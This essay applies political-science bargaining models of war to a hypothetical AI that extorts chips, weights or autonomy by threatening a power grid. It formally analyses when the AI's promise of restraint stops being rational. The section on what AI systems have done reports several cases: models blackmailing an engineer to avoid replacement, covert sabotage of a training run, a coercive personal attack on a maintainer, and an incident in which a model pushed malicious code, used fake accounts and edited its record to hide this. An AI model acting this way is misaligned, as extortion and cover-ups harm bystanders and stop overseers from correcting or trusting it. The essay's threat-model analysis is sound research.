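# Shifting power and broken promises when conceding resources to an AI extortionist

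## What an AI extortionist would demand and why its promise matters

An AI extortionist is a misaligned AI system that threatens harm unless people hand over something it wants. Much of the subject is theoretical because nobody has reported a case on the scale that worries researchers. The theory comes mostly from political science, where scholars have long asked why states sometimes fight when both would have been better off settling.

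Human extortionists mostly want money, but an AI might demand computer chips, a copy of itself or freedom from supervision, each of which would make it more capable. Anyone who meets such a demand then relies on the AI to keep a promise it made when it was weaker.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system has got into the control software of a regional electricity grid and can cut the power to several million people. It demands that the government give it permanent use of a large block of AI chips in a data centre. It threatens to cut the power if the government refuses, and promises to leave the grid alone and ask for nothing more if the government agrees. The government's engineers might be able to disable the AI, but it would do as much damage as it could while they tried.

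The chips are the concession, and the AI's promise to leave the grid alone and make no further demands is its restraint. If the government refuses and sends in the engineers, the two sides are fighting, where "fighting" includes blackouts and server shutdowns as well as the use of weapons.

### Why an AI would want chips

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with those of the people it affects. This can happen by accident, because a modern AI system picks up its goals indirectly from the behaviour its developers reward during training. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) describes two ways for this to go wrong. The developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, or the system may learn a goal that fits every situation in its training but departs from the developers' intention in a new one.

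Such a system could demand compute, its own weights, or autonomy. Compute is the processing power used to run an AI and train its successors, such as the chips in the grid example. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run copies, so an AI that had its own weights could keep running after its developer shut down every machine the developer owned. Autonomy is freedom to act without human approval, monitoring or shutdown.

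Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to want these. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to raise a shop's sales would both do better with more chips and worse if somebody switched them off. Very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Goldstein, who takes the idea from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, uses it to argue that AIs would conflict with humans over power, autonomy and resources whatever else they wanted.

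The argument has exceptions. An AI with one small task to finish by the afternoon gains little from a permanent block of chips, and an AI that cared about staying under human control would see autonomy as a loss. Still, the government can guess what the AI on its grid will ask for without knowing the AI's final goals or assuming it is malicious.

The example also assumes an AI with roughly human-level power, the range to which Goldstein limits his analysis. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people. An extortionist falls within this range almost by definition, because it can hurt the government but can't simply take the chips, or it would have done so already.

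### The threat and the assurance

The AI's message contains two statements. The threat is "pay or I harm you". The assurance is "pay and I will not".

A government has no reason to give an AI extortionist chips unless doing so makes the threatened blackout less likely. This is true even if the AI can black out the grid and would do it, although a blackout would use up its leverage and give everyone a reason to hunt it down. If the power will go off either way, the government gets nothing in return for the chips.

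The threat and the assurance can also work against each other. A short demonstration blackout makes the threat easier to believe, but it doesn't make the assurance more believable and may make it less so, since an AI willing to hurt people for chips this month looks willing to do so again next month. The AI must also promise both to drop this threat and never to make another. The second promise is much harder to believe because it has no end date.

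A government might hand over the chips even if it doubts the AI's assurance. If doing so prevented attacks for a year and the government used that time to secure the grid, it might think the concession worthwhile even if the AI then made new demands. But it would want to know what kind of failure to expect, because an assurance can fail for quite different reasons.

The AI may have lied about its aims. For example, it may have said it wanted one block of chips when it wanted every data centre in the country. In that case the promise was false when the AI made it, and the remedy, if there is one, is to find out what the AI really wants.

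The AI may instead have told the truth about its aims, but it faces no penalty for making another demand. After the payment, it is still in the grid's control software and can easily repeat a threat that has already worked. A blackmailer who keeps the photographs poses the same problem. In both cases, the remedies are to take away the means of making the threat or to penalize a second demand.

The payment itself may also have made the AI stronger, and this is the failure that matters most when the payment is compute, weights or autonomy. It can occur without the other two. Suppose the AI sincerely means to keep its word, gives up its hold on the grid on the day it receives the chips, and the engineers close the hole it came in by. It still has much more computing power, which it can use to find a way into the water system or the banks, and to survive the engineers' next attempt to disable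 it. A fresh demand might have been a bad bet for the AI before the payment and a good one after it. Its sincerity on the day is not much help, because it now stands to gain more by breaking its word. How large that gain must be before the promise stops making sense can be worked out fairly exactly, and depends on how much the chips improve the AI's chances in a fight.

### Power that grows without any payment

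AI systems may grow stronger whatever the government does about the chips. Most of Goldstein's discussion of shifting power concerns this kind of growth. He expects AIs to gain on humans because developers keep adding data and compute, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models get larger, and because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A side that expects to decline has a motive to fight early, while its chances are still good. Political scientists call this preventive war.

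He then turns, much more briefly, to bargains that would themselves shift power. His main example is two countries disputing a territory whose resources or high ground would strengthen whichever country got it. His AI examples include off-switches and a right to self-improvement. The chips in the grid example are like the disputed territory, because handing them over would also shift power.

The government's options depend on where the AI's added strength would come from. If the AI will be twice as strong next year because of research elsewhere, withholding the chips won't prevent that, and the government must either fight now or settle and fight later from a worse position. If the added strength would come from the chips, the government can prevent the shift in power. It can refuse, hand over fewer chips, or look for something else to offer that the AI values but cannot turn into power.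 A real case would probably involve both sources, and a government that attributed all of the AI's growth to outside research might hand over chips it should have withheld.

The AI also benefits from making a promise the government can believe. The government may refuse to hand over the chips if it expects the AI to break even an honest promise once it has them. An AI that would have been content with one block then gets a fight instead of a deal.

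### Conflict as a failed bargain

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain this outcome, a fight that neither side wanted. The model goes back to James Fearon (1995), and Goldstein's paper applies it to conflict between AI and humanity.

Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose the AI and the government are equally likely to win, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the contested resources. Each side then has an even chance at the four fifths that survive, so it can expect two fifths on average. A peaceful split can give each side two fifths and still leave a fifth to share. The numbers change with the odds, but as long as fighting destroys something and the two sides agree on the odds, some deal is better for both than fighting.

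The two sides may still fight because of hidden information. They may disagree about who would win, and each may hold out for more than the other will give. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely with AI, because nobody knows how to turn a score on a capability test into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Bluffing can make the disagreement worse. If the AI exaggerates its hold on the grid and the government overrates its engineers, they may fight even though both would have accepted a deal had they known the facts.

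The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. An AI that grows stronger from the resources it is given creates this problem. Goldstein, following the political scientist Robert Powell, notes that commitment problems can cause war even when neither side hides anything. Better tools for reading an AI's internal workings would therefore help a great deal against lies and bluffs, but they would not by themselves solve the commitment problem. Even if engineers could read the AI's plans perfectly, they would be no safer if they found that it fully intends to keep its promise but would gain by breaking it in a year, once it had the chips.

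All of this assumes that both parties pursue their goals more or less rationally. Goldstein states this assumption and calls his analysis a worst case, in that war can come even when both sides play as well as they can. There is little evidence yet on whether real AI systems bargain this way.

### What AI systems have done so far

Nobody has reported an AI gaining compute, weights or autonomy by threatening people. AI systems have put pressure on people in experiments and a few real incidents, but these cases provide far more evidence about AI threats than about whether an AI would keep its promises.

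The clearest examples of blackmail come from Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment". In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would choose blackmail if it had other ways out. Anthropic found some behaviour of this kind in models from every developer it tested, often against direct instructions, but said at the time that it had seen no evidence of it in real deployments.

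This is extortion in the full sense, with a threat, a demand and at least an implied promise of silence. The demand is even close to a demand for autonomy, since the model was trying to avoid being switched off. But the 96% figure measures how often the model made threats, not what a model would do with the secret once the engineer had given in. Staying in service would also have left the model with roughly the power it already had.

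Newer models do better on these particular tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios, but the paper also found other failures. In 11 of 20 attempts at one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI training run it objected to, while ten of the other eleven models never did so covertly. This was sabotage rather than extortion, and the researchers were deliberately looking for bad behaviour. The paper also describes a real case of coercion, though only over one code change. An autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, to make him reverse his rejection of its code.

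A more serious case followed in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says that when someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

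This kind of pressure falls short of extortion, because UK AISI describes deception and social engineering but no offer to leave the maintainer alone in return for approval. The episode also doesn't look like a grab for power. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) think the likely motive was to finish the assigned task, though they call this difficult to analyse. If they are right, the case supports one part of the argument about goals, that an AI can act against a bystander to achieve an objective unrelated to harming anyone.

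They also tested other models for this behaviour, using 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The drop among newer Anthropic models is hard to interpret because those models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is less reliable because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

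Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it attacked in every sample they observed when left to continue the task, and in 3 of 25 even when they added an explicit instruction not to attack to its notes. What a model says when questioned can therefore be a poor guide to what it does during a long job, and a government would have reason to consider this when weighing a promise about its grid. However, the evidence comes only from hacking exercises and concerns a model that already acted against what it said. No one had conceded any resources to Mythos 5, so the replays don't show how an AI that meant its promise would behave once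 a concession had made it stronger.

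## When a promise of restraint stops being rational

Once an AI extortionist has the chips, whether it gains by keeping its promise depends on how much the deal gives it, how much the chips raise its chance of winning a fight, and how much a fight would destroy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out this calculation for states bargaining over territory. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI, so the numbers here are illustrative.

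### What each side could get by fighting

Powell begins with a stake that two sides can divide, and gives it a total size of 1. In the grid example the stake is everything the AI and the government are competing over, including the chips and control of the machines that use them. If they fight, the winner takes whatever survives. The AI wins with probability p, and the fight destroys a fraction d of the stake whoever wins. On average the AI can expect

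p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − d).

The AI's fallback, the payoff it can secure without anyone's agreement, is p(1 − d). People's fallback is (1 − p)(1 − d). The two add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful settlement leaves the sides an extra d to share.

Let d be 0.2, and suppose the AI already holds 0.20 of the stake and has a 30% chance of winning a fight. Its fallback, fighting, is worth 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. That is more than it holds, so it would rather fight than leave things as they are, and its threat is believable. People would get 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a fight.

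If the odds (p) never changed, people should concede. They could raise the AI's share from 0.20 to 0.24, at which point it would gain nothing by fighting, and keep 0.76 for themselves. Powell shows that the same reasoning holds however large a concession it takes to satisfy the other side. The AI gets the value of its fallback either way, so the side that concedes keeps everything saved by avoiding the fight. But this reasoning depends on p staying the same, and conceding chips changes it.

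### Testing the promise

Suppose the AI demands another 0.10 and promises to stop at 0.30. Once it has the chips, its chance of winning rises to some higher number, p′. It can keep the deal and have 0.30, or fight and expect p′(1 − d). Keeping the promise is rational only if

0.30 ≥ p′(1 − d).

More generally, a deal that leaves the AI a share x passes the test if x is at least p(x)(1 − d), where p(x) is the AI's chance of winning when it holds x. If d is 0.2, a promise to stop at 0.30 fails once p′ rises above 0.375.

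The AI's odds before the payment don't appear in the test. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make a similar point about how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They call it the power shift problem: a penalty that would deter a country today may look trivial to it after a large gain in power. They also describe a "type shift", in which the actor's aims change as it grows stronger. The test assumes that the AI wants the same things before and after the payment.

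The table shows the outcome of the same demand for three possible values of p′. We assume that when the promise fails, people appease the AI again by raising its share to its new fallback, and that both sides are patient, so only the long-run division matters.

| AI's chance of winning after the concession | AI's new fallback | Promise to stop at 0.30 | What people end up with | Better choice for people, who get 0.56 by fighting now |
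|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.28 | Holds | 0.70 | Concede |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Fails | 0.60 | Concede |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | Fails | 0.44 | Refuse |

When p′ is 0.50, people should still concede, even though they can know in advance that the AI will demand more later. They will have to give up a further 0.10, which leaves them with 0.60, more than the 0.56 they would expect from a fight. The AI's broken promise therefore doesn't make conceding a mistake unless its later demands would leave people worse off than fighting now.

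In the last row, no fight takes place if people concede, but they still lose out because they must live with the terms a much stronger AI can insist on. Fearon makes this point about declining states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. They attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, whether or not they expect anyone to attack them. Showing that the AI would never black out the grid once it had its chips would therefore not be a good reason to hand them over.

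Patience matters most in the last row, where people keep 0.70 until the AI makes its second demand. A government that cared mainly about the coming year might accept that. If the second demand arrives after one period, conceding is better whenever the discount factor δ, the weight on each period relative to the one before, is below about 0.54. Using the year to secure the grid would be a better reason to concede, because it would lower p′.

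### The general condition for a fight

Powell's general result covers any situation in which power shifts from one period to the next. Suppose a new stake of size 1 arrives every period. With a discount factor of δ, the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today, or 10 if δ is 0.9. Let M₁(t) be the most the AI can guarantee itself from period t onwards, by fighting if it has to, and let M₂(t) be the same for people.

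People will hold off fighting in period t only if peace gives them at least M₂(t). The most generous AI imaginable could let them have all of this period's stake, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it could let them have everything except what it could by then take by force, which comes to B − M₁(t+1). Nobody would believe an offer better than that, because the AI would be promising to accept less than it could get by fighting. So peace fails if

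M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Since 1 + δB equals B, this rearranges into the form Powell uses:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side is the growth in what the AI can guarantee itself from one period to the next, with the later figure discounted. The right-hand side is what would remain of the whole stream after each party received the most it could guarantee itself. Political scientists call this remainder the bargaining surplus, and here it equals what a fight would destroy. A fight is certain when the left-hand side is larger, meaning that power shifts by more in one period than peace would save.

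Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a version of this result that allows random shifts in power, and found the same mechanism in existing models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In the paper's easier reading of the condition, no deal can satisfy both sides if what one can secure now plus what the other can secure next period exceeds everything there is to divide. For patient players, these totals are 0.84, 0.96 and 1.12 in the three rows of the table, and only the last exceeds 1.

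To apply the condition to the AI's demand, suppose the concession raises its chance of winning from p to p + Δ. Then M₁(t) is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ), M₁(t+1) is (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), and the surplus is d/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ and letting δ approach 1 leaves Δ(1 − d) > d, or

Δ > d/(1 − d).

When d is 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, so people should refuse a concession that would raise the AI's chance of winning from 0.30 to more than 0.55. At exactly 0.55, the AI's fallback is 0.44, which leaves people with 0.56, the same as they would get by fighting instead of conceding.

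Powell's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a fight. It assumes that the side gaining power would give up the entire stake for one period as compensation, which is hard to imagine an extortionist doing. In the last row of the table, the condition guarantees a fight only if δ is above about 0.79, but people offered nothing more than their 0.70 would refuse at a δ of 0.54.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to power shifts as the theory predicts. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had volunteers play a two-stage bargaining game in which one player's chance of winning a fight rose between the stages. The players losing power started fewer wars when the shift was smaller. This supports the direction of the effect but not the exact threshold, and the players were human. Powell (2004) also reports a doubt that applies to real wars, which is that the shifts in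 military power from uneven economic growth may be too small to cause wars in this way. A single delivery of chips could shift power much faster than economic growth does, but that depends on how useful the chips are in a fight.

The condition also assumes the size of the power shift is fixed. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows, in a model with full information, that power shifts never lead to war if the two sides can negotiate over the sources of their power. On that view, the government in the last row was too quick to choose between conceding and fighting, because it could have negotiated over the shift itself.

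### Why a worse threat can justify a larger concession

The threshold d/(1 − d) rises with d, so the more of the stake a fight would destroy, the larger the power shift people should accept to avoid it. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the stake, a rational target accepts a rise of up to 0.25 in the AI's chance of winning. If it would destroy half, the threshold is 1, which is the most a probability can rise.

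For an AI that starts with p at 0.30, conceding is the better choice once d exceeds about 0.41, however far power shifts. Even an AI certain to win would then rather settle for 1 − d than fight and destroy d, so people could count on keeping d. This result is alarming because it appears to reward the AI for making its threats as destructive as possible, but it depends on some strong assumptions.

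One assumption is that the AI loses as much from the destruction as people do. A ruined city might mean little to an AI that cares only about chips. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models each side's losses from conflict separately. Doing the same here changes the answer considerably. If people would lose half of whatever they won in a fight and the AI would lose nothing, people with a 70% chance of winning should refuse any rise in p of more than 0.35. If they would lose a fifth, the limit is 0.14, and the middle row of the table becomes a case for refusal.

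The AI may also lose less from fighting as it grows because, as Goldstein notes, the losses from conflict shrink when one side becomes vastly more powerful than the other. Suppose a fight today would destroy half the stake, so that people can expect only 0.35 from it, and suppose the chips would raise p to 0.70. If a later fight would also destroy half, people who concede would keep 0.65. But if the stronger AI could win while destroying only a twentieth, it could expect 0.665 from fighting. People who concede would then keep only 0.335, so refusing would be slightly better for them, even if it led to a fight that destroyed half the stake.

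The timing of the harm matters too. In Powell's set-up, refusing starts the fight, so a high d is a reason not to refuse. Mohseni considers people who can halt an AI's growth without a fight and keep the terms they already have. These people are more willing to halt it when later conflict would be more costly, because that higher cost would weaken their position in the next bargain. An extortionist can exploit only the harm it can already do, and any further harm that the chips would enable is a reason not to hand them over.

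A temporary harm also counts for much less than d suggests, because d is a permanent loss, measured as a fraction of the whole stream. Suppose a blackout destroyed a fifth of one year's stake, and people discounted the future at 5% a year. The whole stream would be worth 20 years' stakes, so the loss would be only 1% of it, and the largest acceptable rise in p would fall from 0.25 to about 0.01. By this calculation, a government should resist a demand for chips backed only by the threat of a short blackout, unless the chips would add almost nothing to the AI's power. The calculation leaves out deaths in hospitals without electricity, which a government may refuse to measure as a fraction of the stake.

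### Who sets the terms of the next deal

In the table, people settle each new demand at the AI's fallback and keep the whole bargaining surplus. That makes sense if people make the offers and the AI can only accept them or fight. But an extortionist makes the demands, so it may be able to claim the surplus itself.

In Fearon's model, the rising side changes the division on its own, and the other side must either accept or start a war. In the middle row of the table, people's fallback after the concession is 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40, and an AI with this kind of bargaining power could push them down to it. Fighting at the outset would have given them 0.56. Even in the first row, the AI could push them down to 0.52. If people are patient enough, any lasting rise in power is a reason to refuse against such an AI. Powell finds the same contrast in the appendix to his 2006 paper. When the declining side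 makes the offers, a sudden jump in power must reach d/(1 − d) to guarantee a fight, but when the rising side makes them, a jump of any size can lead to one.

The first row also shows that the test for restraint is enough only where people can keep what they have by refusing to hand it over. Suppose the AI has its 0.30 and a fallback of 0.28, and then threatens to fight unless it gets more. People can refuse, because the AI would be worse off carrying out the threat. But suppose it quietly takes over a second data centre and leaves people to decide whether to fight for it. They might well let the AI keep it, and the AI could repeat this until it held 0.48.

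Fearon observes that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising side would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining side would have no need to fight early. A government that could make such a commitment might hold the AI close to its fallback. In the middle row, conceding would be worthwhile only if the government kept at least four fifths of the surplus.

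### When nobody knows the odds

All these calculations assume that both sides know p and p′. Goldstein doubts this, partly because there is no earlier war to learn from. A conflict with an AI might also be fought over data and networks rather than territory. Weapons designed to hurt people may do nothing to software, and an AI may make decisions far faster than people can follow. A target also has to estimate how much p would change, which is harder than estimating p. In the middle row, if the true rise were a little over 0.05 larger than the target's estimate, refusal would be the better choice.

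The AI may exaggerate its present strength and play down how much the chips would add. Capability tests may not settle the matter. Mohseni considers a model in which people would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable. If hiding is easy enough and such AIs are not too common, all of them hide their capability, including those with good intentions, so the tests fail when people need them.

Uncertainty can also favour conceding. Slantchev's lecture notes *Rationalist Theories of War* suggest that a side unsure how far it will decline may risk peace. If people thought the three rows of the table equally likely, conceding would give them 0.58 on average, slightly more than the 0.56 from refusing. If they could rule out the first row, the average would drop to 0.52, and they should refuse. Both averages assume that people find out how strong the AI has become in time to meet its next demand.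 Otherwise they might offer too little and end up in the fight they had made concessions to avoid.

### When the target is divided

The model treats "people" as a single player, but the government that decides may gain or lose in ways its citizens do not. Powell splits one side into two factions and assumes that winning a war helps the faction in charge stay in power. Suppose the leaders facing the AI have an even chance of keeping office if they settle and a 90% chance if they fight and win, and that whoever is out of office gets a fifth of people's resources. With p at 0.30 and d at 0.2, these leaders will settle only if people keep at least about 0.83 of the stake. The AI won't accept less than 0.24, which leaves at most 0.76 for people, so the leaders fight, even though a deal would have been better for the country and would not have strengthened the AI.

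Leaders can also be biased toward paying. If they expected to lose office over a blackout, they might pay in the case shown in the last row of the table, where the public would be better off if they refused.

If the AI can get the same chips from another country, a government that refuses keeps its own chips but can't prevent the shift in power. Mohseni finds that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition among the groups leaves each no better off than it would be with no deal. So refusal works best when the potential suppliers refuse together.

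Other AIs may also be watching, so a government might refuse a demand it could meet in order to discourage the next extortionist. That motive would strengthen the case for fighting in every row of the table. Slantchev's notes are skeptical of this kind of reasoning because a reputation depends on how others interpret an action. Another AI might take refusal as a sign of strength, or it might conclude that it needs a worse threat.

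### Fights that settle nothing and losses with no price

In Powell's model, the winner takes everything that survives and keeps it for good, but a victory over an AI may not last. The government's engineers could retake every data centre and miss one copy of the weights. Suppose a quarter of people's victories were temporary, and the AI eventually took everything in those cases. People's fallback in the example would drop from 0.56 to 0.42. Victories in a fight after the concession could be temporary too, so people who conceded in the last row would keep 0.38 instead of 0.44. Refusal would still be better, but by much less.

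An inconclusive fight can still be useful. In the models Slantchev describes, fighting can slow the rising side's gains until the remaining shift is small enough for a peaceful settlement. A government that couldn't destroy the AI might still cut off its supply of new chips for a few years and then negotiate.

Paying has continuing costs if people must permanently guard against the AI. Powell shows that a state may prefer war when the permanent cost of deterring an enemy exceeds the cost of fighting, and cites President Eisenhower's worry in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. In the middle row of the table, a permanent guard costing 0.05 of the stake would reduce what people keep from 0.60 to 0.55. Fighting would then be slightly better, provided that winning removed the need for a guard.

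Extinction fits the model worst of all. The model gives people a payoff of zero if they lose a fight, as though nothing could be worse than losing the whole stake. Suppose instead that an AI victory gives them a payoff of −L, measured in the same units as the stake. With p at 0.30, their payoff from fighting becomes 0.56 − 0.3L. In the last row of the table, conceding leaves them 0.44, so it becomes the better choice once L exceeds 0.4.

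If L is enormous, as most people would say of extinction, the shares hardly matter, and people should choose whichever course is less likely to end in an AI victory. Refusing carries a 30% risk. Conceding raises the AI's chance of winning a later fight to 70%, but that fight may never happen. Conceding is therefore safer only if the chance of a later fight is below about 43%. The model can't supply that probability, because two sides that know the odds would always reach a second deal in the last row. The danger of a later fight comes from misjudged odds and bluffs, which the model leaves out.

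## Many small concessions and single large jumps in power

An AI extortionist could demand a few racks of chips at a time instead of a whole block. Each demand might seem too small to risk a blackout over, but each concession would make the AI a little stronger when it made the next one. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem for states dividing territory, where land a state gains now improves its odds in a later war. He found that the inability to promise restraint need not cause a fight, but in some cases this is because one side gives up everything it has, piece by piece.

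### How much the AI can demand at a time

The bargaining proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round, the AI holds some share of the stake, xₜ₋₁. It demands a new share, xₜ, and people either accept or fight. If they fight, the AI's chance of winning is p(xₜ₋₁), which depends on its old share because it has not had time to use the new chips. If they accept, its chance of winning rises to p(xₜ) in the next round. A round therefore lasts as long as the AI needs to turn a concession into strength.

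The stake, the discount factor δ and the winner's prize are as before, but Fearon treats the cost of fighting as a one-off loss and not as a permanent fraction of the stake. People lose c₂ and the AI loses c₁. People's fallback is then

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c₂.

The AI will ask for the largest share that people would accept, and it will do the same in every later round. People who accept therefore get 1 − xₜ for one round, followed by a position worth exactly as much as their new, lower fallback. The AI's best demand makes them indifferent between accepting and fighting now:

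(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c₂ = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c₂].

Fearon proved that if p(x) is continuous (has no sudden jumps), the AI can always find such a demand unless it is already strong enough to demand everything and get it. Either way, the two sides never fight, because the AI does better by making the demand and getting what a fight would have destroyed.

Let δ be 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10, and let c₂ be 1, a tenth of that. Suppose the AI starts with a share of 0.30 and its chance of winning equals its share, so p(x) = x. People can then expect 7 − 1 = 6 from fighting. If the AI demands 0.31, accepting gives them 0.69 this round and future rounds worth 0.9 × (6.9 − 1) = 5.31 today. The total is also 6, so they give in. With this power curve, the largest increase they will accept in a round is always c₂(1 − δ)², which is 0.01 here.

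In the next round the AI demands 0.32, and people give in again for the same reason. The AI holds everything after about 70 rounds. It could finish about nine rounds sooner, because once people are down to 0.10, they would lose as much by fighting as they could hope to win, so they would do no worse by handing over the rest.

If the concession instead adds nothing to the AI's power, its chance of winning stays at 0.30. The AI could demand 0.10 at once, which would leave people with 0.60 a round, again worth 6. It would then have to stop. So people resist harder when a concession strengthens the AI, and at first they give up only a tenth as much. They take ten rounds to lose what they would otherwise have lost in one, but the losses then continue.

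In *Bargaining and War*, a review of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2013) derive the same result and call it by its common name, "salami tactics". They point out that the peace doesn't depend on one side making all the demands, although the final division does.

### Losing everything without a fight

Fearon calls the outcome efficient, which in this model means only that no fight destroys part of the stake. An outcome can be efficient even if people end up with nothing.

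People agree to this because, at the start, the whole series of concessions is worth 6 to them, the same as they would get by fighting. The AI gets the other 4, compared with at most 3 from a fight. The series is worth that much to people because most of their losses come late and the model discounts them heavily. With δ at 0.9, the seventieth round counts for less than a thousandth as much as the first. A government that gave equal weight to the people alive in that round would have a much stronger reason to fight early.

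The rate of loss depends mainly on this discounting. Suppose people would lose a tenth of everything they stand to divide with the AI if they fought, whatever their discount factor. If they gave each round only half the weight of the one before, the slices would be 0.05 and the AI would need only 14 rounds. Making demands more often would not help the AI much, because people discount less over a month than over a year and would give up proportionally less each time. If people discount by a tenth a year, the AI gains about 1% of that total a year whether it makes demands annually or monthly.

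The AI can take larger slices when people fear losing everything. The calculation so far has treated people as risk-neutral, meaning they value every part of their share equally. If they instead care most about keeping at least something, and value a share at its square root, the AI's first slice rises from 0.01 to about 0.025. People could lose everything at once in a fight but lose very little now by conceding a slice, so the more they fear total defeat, the more they will concede to put off the risk. The AI can exploit this fear even though the concessions lead to the outcome people feared.

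### When the concessions stop by themselves

The AI doesn't always end up with everything. The result depends on how steeply its chance of winning rises with its share of resources, which Fearon relates to an old distinction in the study of war between "offence dominance" and "defence dominance". Near an even division, a small gain in resources greatly improves a side's odds under offence dominance but only slightly under defence dominance, where a side with few resources can still defend itself well.

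He illustrates both with a straight line on which equal shares mean even odds:

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx.

The slope b is below 1 under defence dominance and above 1 under offence dominance. (On the steeper line, p stays at 0 or 1 once it gets there.) The balance point, where the AI neither gains nor loses from one round to the next, is

x* = ½ + c₂(1 − δ)/(1 − b).

With δ at 0.9 and c₂ at 1, this is 0.70 for a slope of 0.5 and 0.30 for a slope of 1.5.

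| How the AI's chance of winning depends on its share | Share at the start | Share after one round | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slope 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.336 | 0.70 |
| Slope 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Slope 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.352 | 1 |
| Slope 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.10 |

With a slope of 0.5, each 0.10 that people hand over lowers their future income by 1 but lowers their fallback, which is what they could get by fighting, by only 0.5. At the start they hold 0.70, worth 7 if they could keep it, and their fallback is 5. When the AI reaches 0.70, they hold 0.30, worth 3, and their fallback is also 3, so they would fight over any further demand. It is then rational for the AI to stop there, even without a promise. An AI that began with 0.90 would have to give some of it back to avoid a fight.

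A slope of 1.5 reverses this. Each 0.10 conceded still lowers people's future income by 1, but it lowers their fallback by 1.5, so every concession leaves them less able to refuse the next. An AI that starts at 0.35 takes everything within about 70 rounds.

An AI that starts with a share of 0.25 is below the balance point of 0.30. People would rather fight than leave it with that much, so it has to hand back a little, which weakens it and forces it to hand back more. After about 30 rounds it has only 0.10, which people let it keep because they would lose as much by crushing it as its share is worth. An AI that starts exactly at the balance point would stay there only if nothing ever disturbed it.

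Fearon shows that these patterns hold under a wide range of bargaining procedures, as long as either side can fight in any round and the shares move in only one direction. If defence dominates, a peaceful series of deals ends in a division near the middle, unless one side starts with almost nothing. If offence dominates and the starting shares are unequal enough, such a series eliminates or nearly eliminates the weaker side.

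A slope of exactly 1 is an exception. Neither side would ever rather fight than keep its present share, so the outcome depends entirely on the bargaining procedure. If people could make the demands and the AI would lose 1 by fighting, the AI would be the one to lose 0.01 a round. On a curve like this, a government's most useful step might be to stop being the side that answers ultimatums.

Even when the slope is gentle, the balance point depends heavily on the AI's general fighting ability. Fearon's examples give even odds to sides with equal resources, but he notes that one side may be better at turning resources into strength. If the slope were 0.5 and the AI's chance of winning were 10 percentage points higher at every share, the balance point would move from 0.70 to 0.90. With an advantage of 15 points, people would lose everything. If people instead used the early rounds to secure the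 grid and their other systems, and this cut the AI's chances by 10 points, the concessions would stop at 0.50.

All of this requires knowing the shape of the power curve, which nobody has measured for an AI. The shape may well differ between compute, weights and autonomy.

### What slow concession requires

The economists Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The Slippery Slope of Concession*, they showed that the likely loser of a conflict can always avoid it through a series of small concessions, each of which still makes sense to both sides when the time comes to make it. They assume that the facts are common knowledge and that both sides discount the future at the same rate. Both assumptions look doubtful for an AI extortionist.

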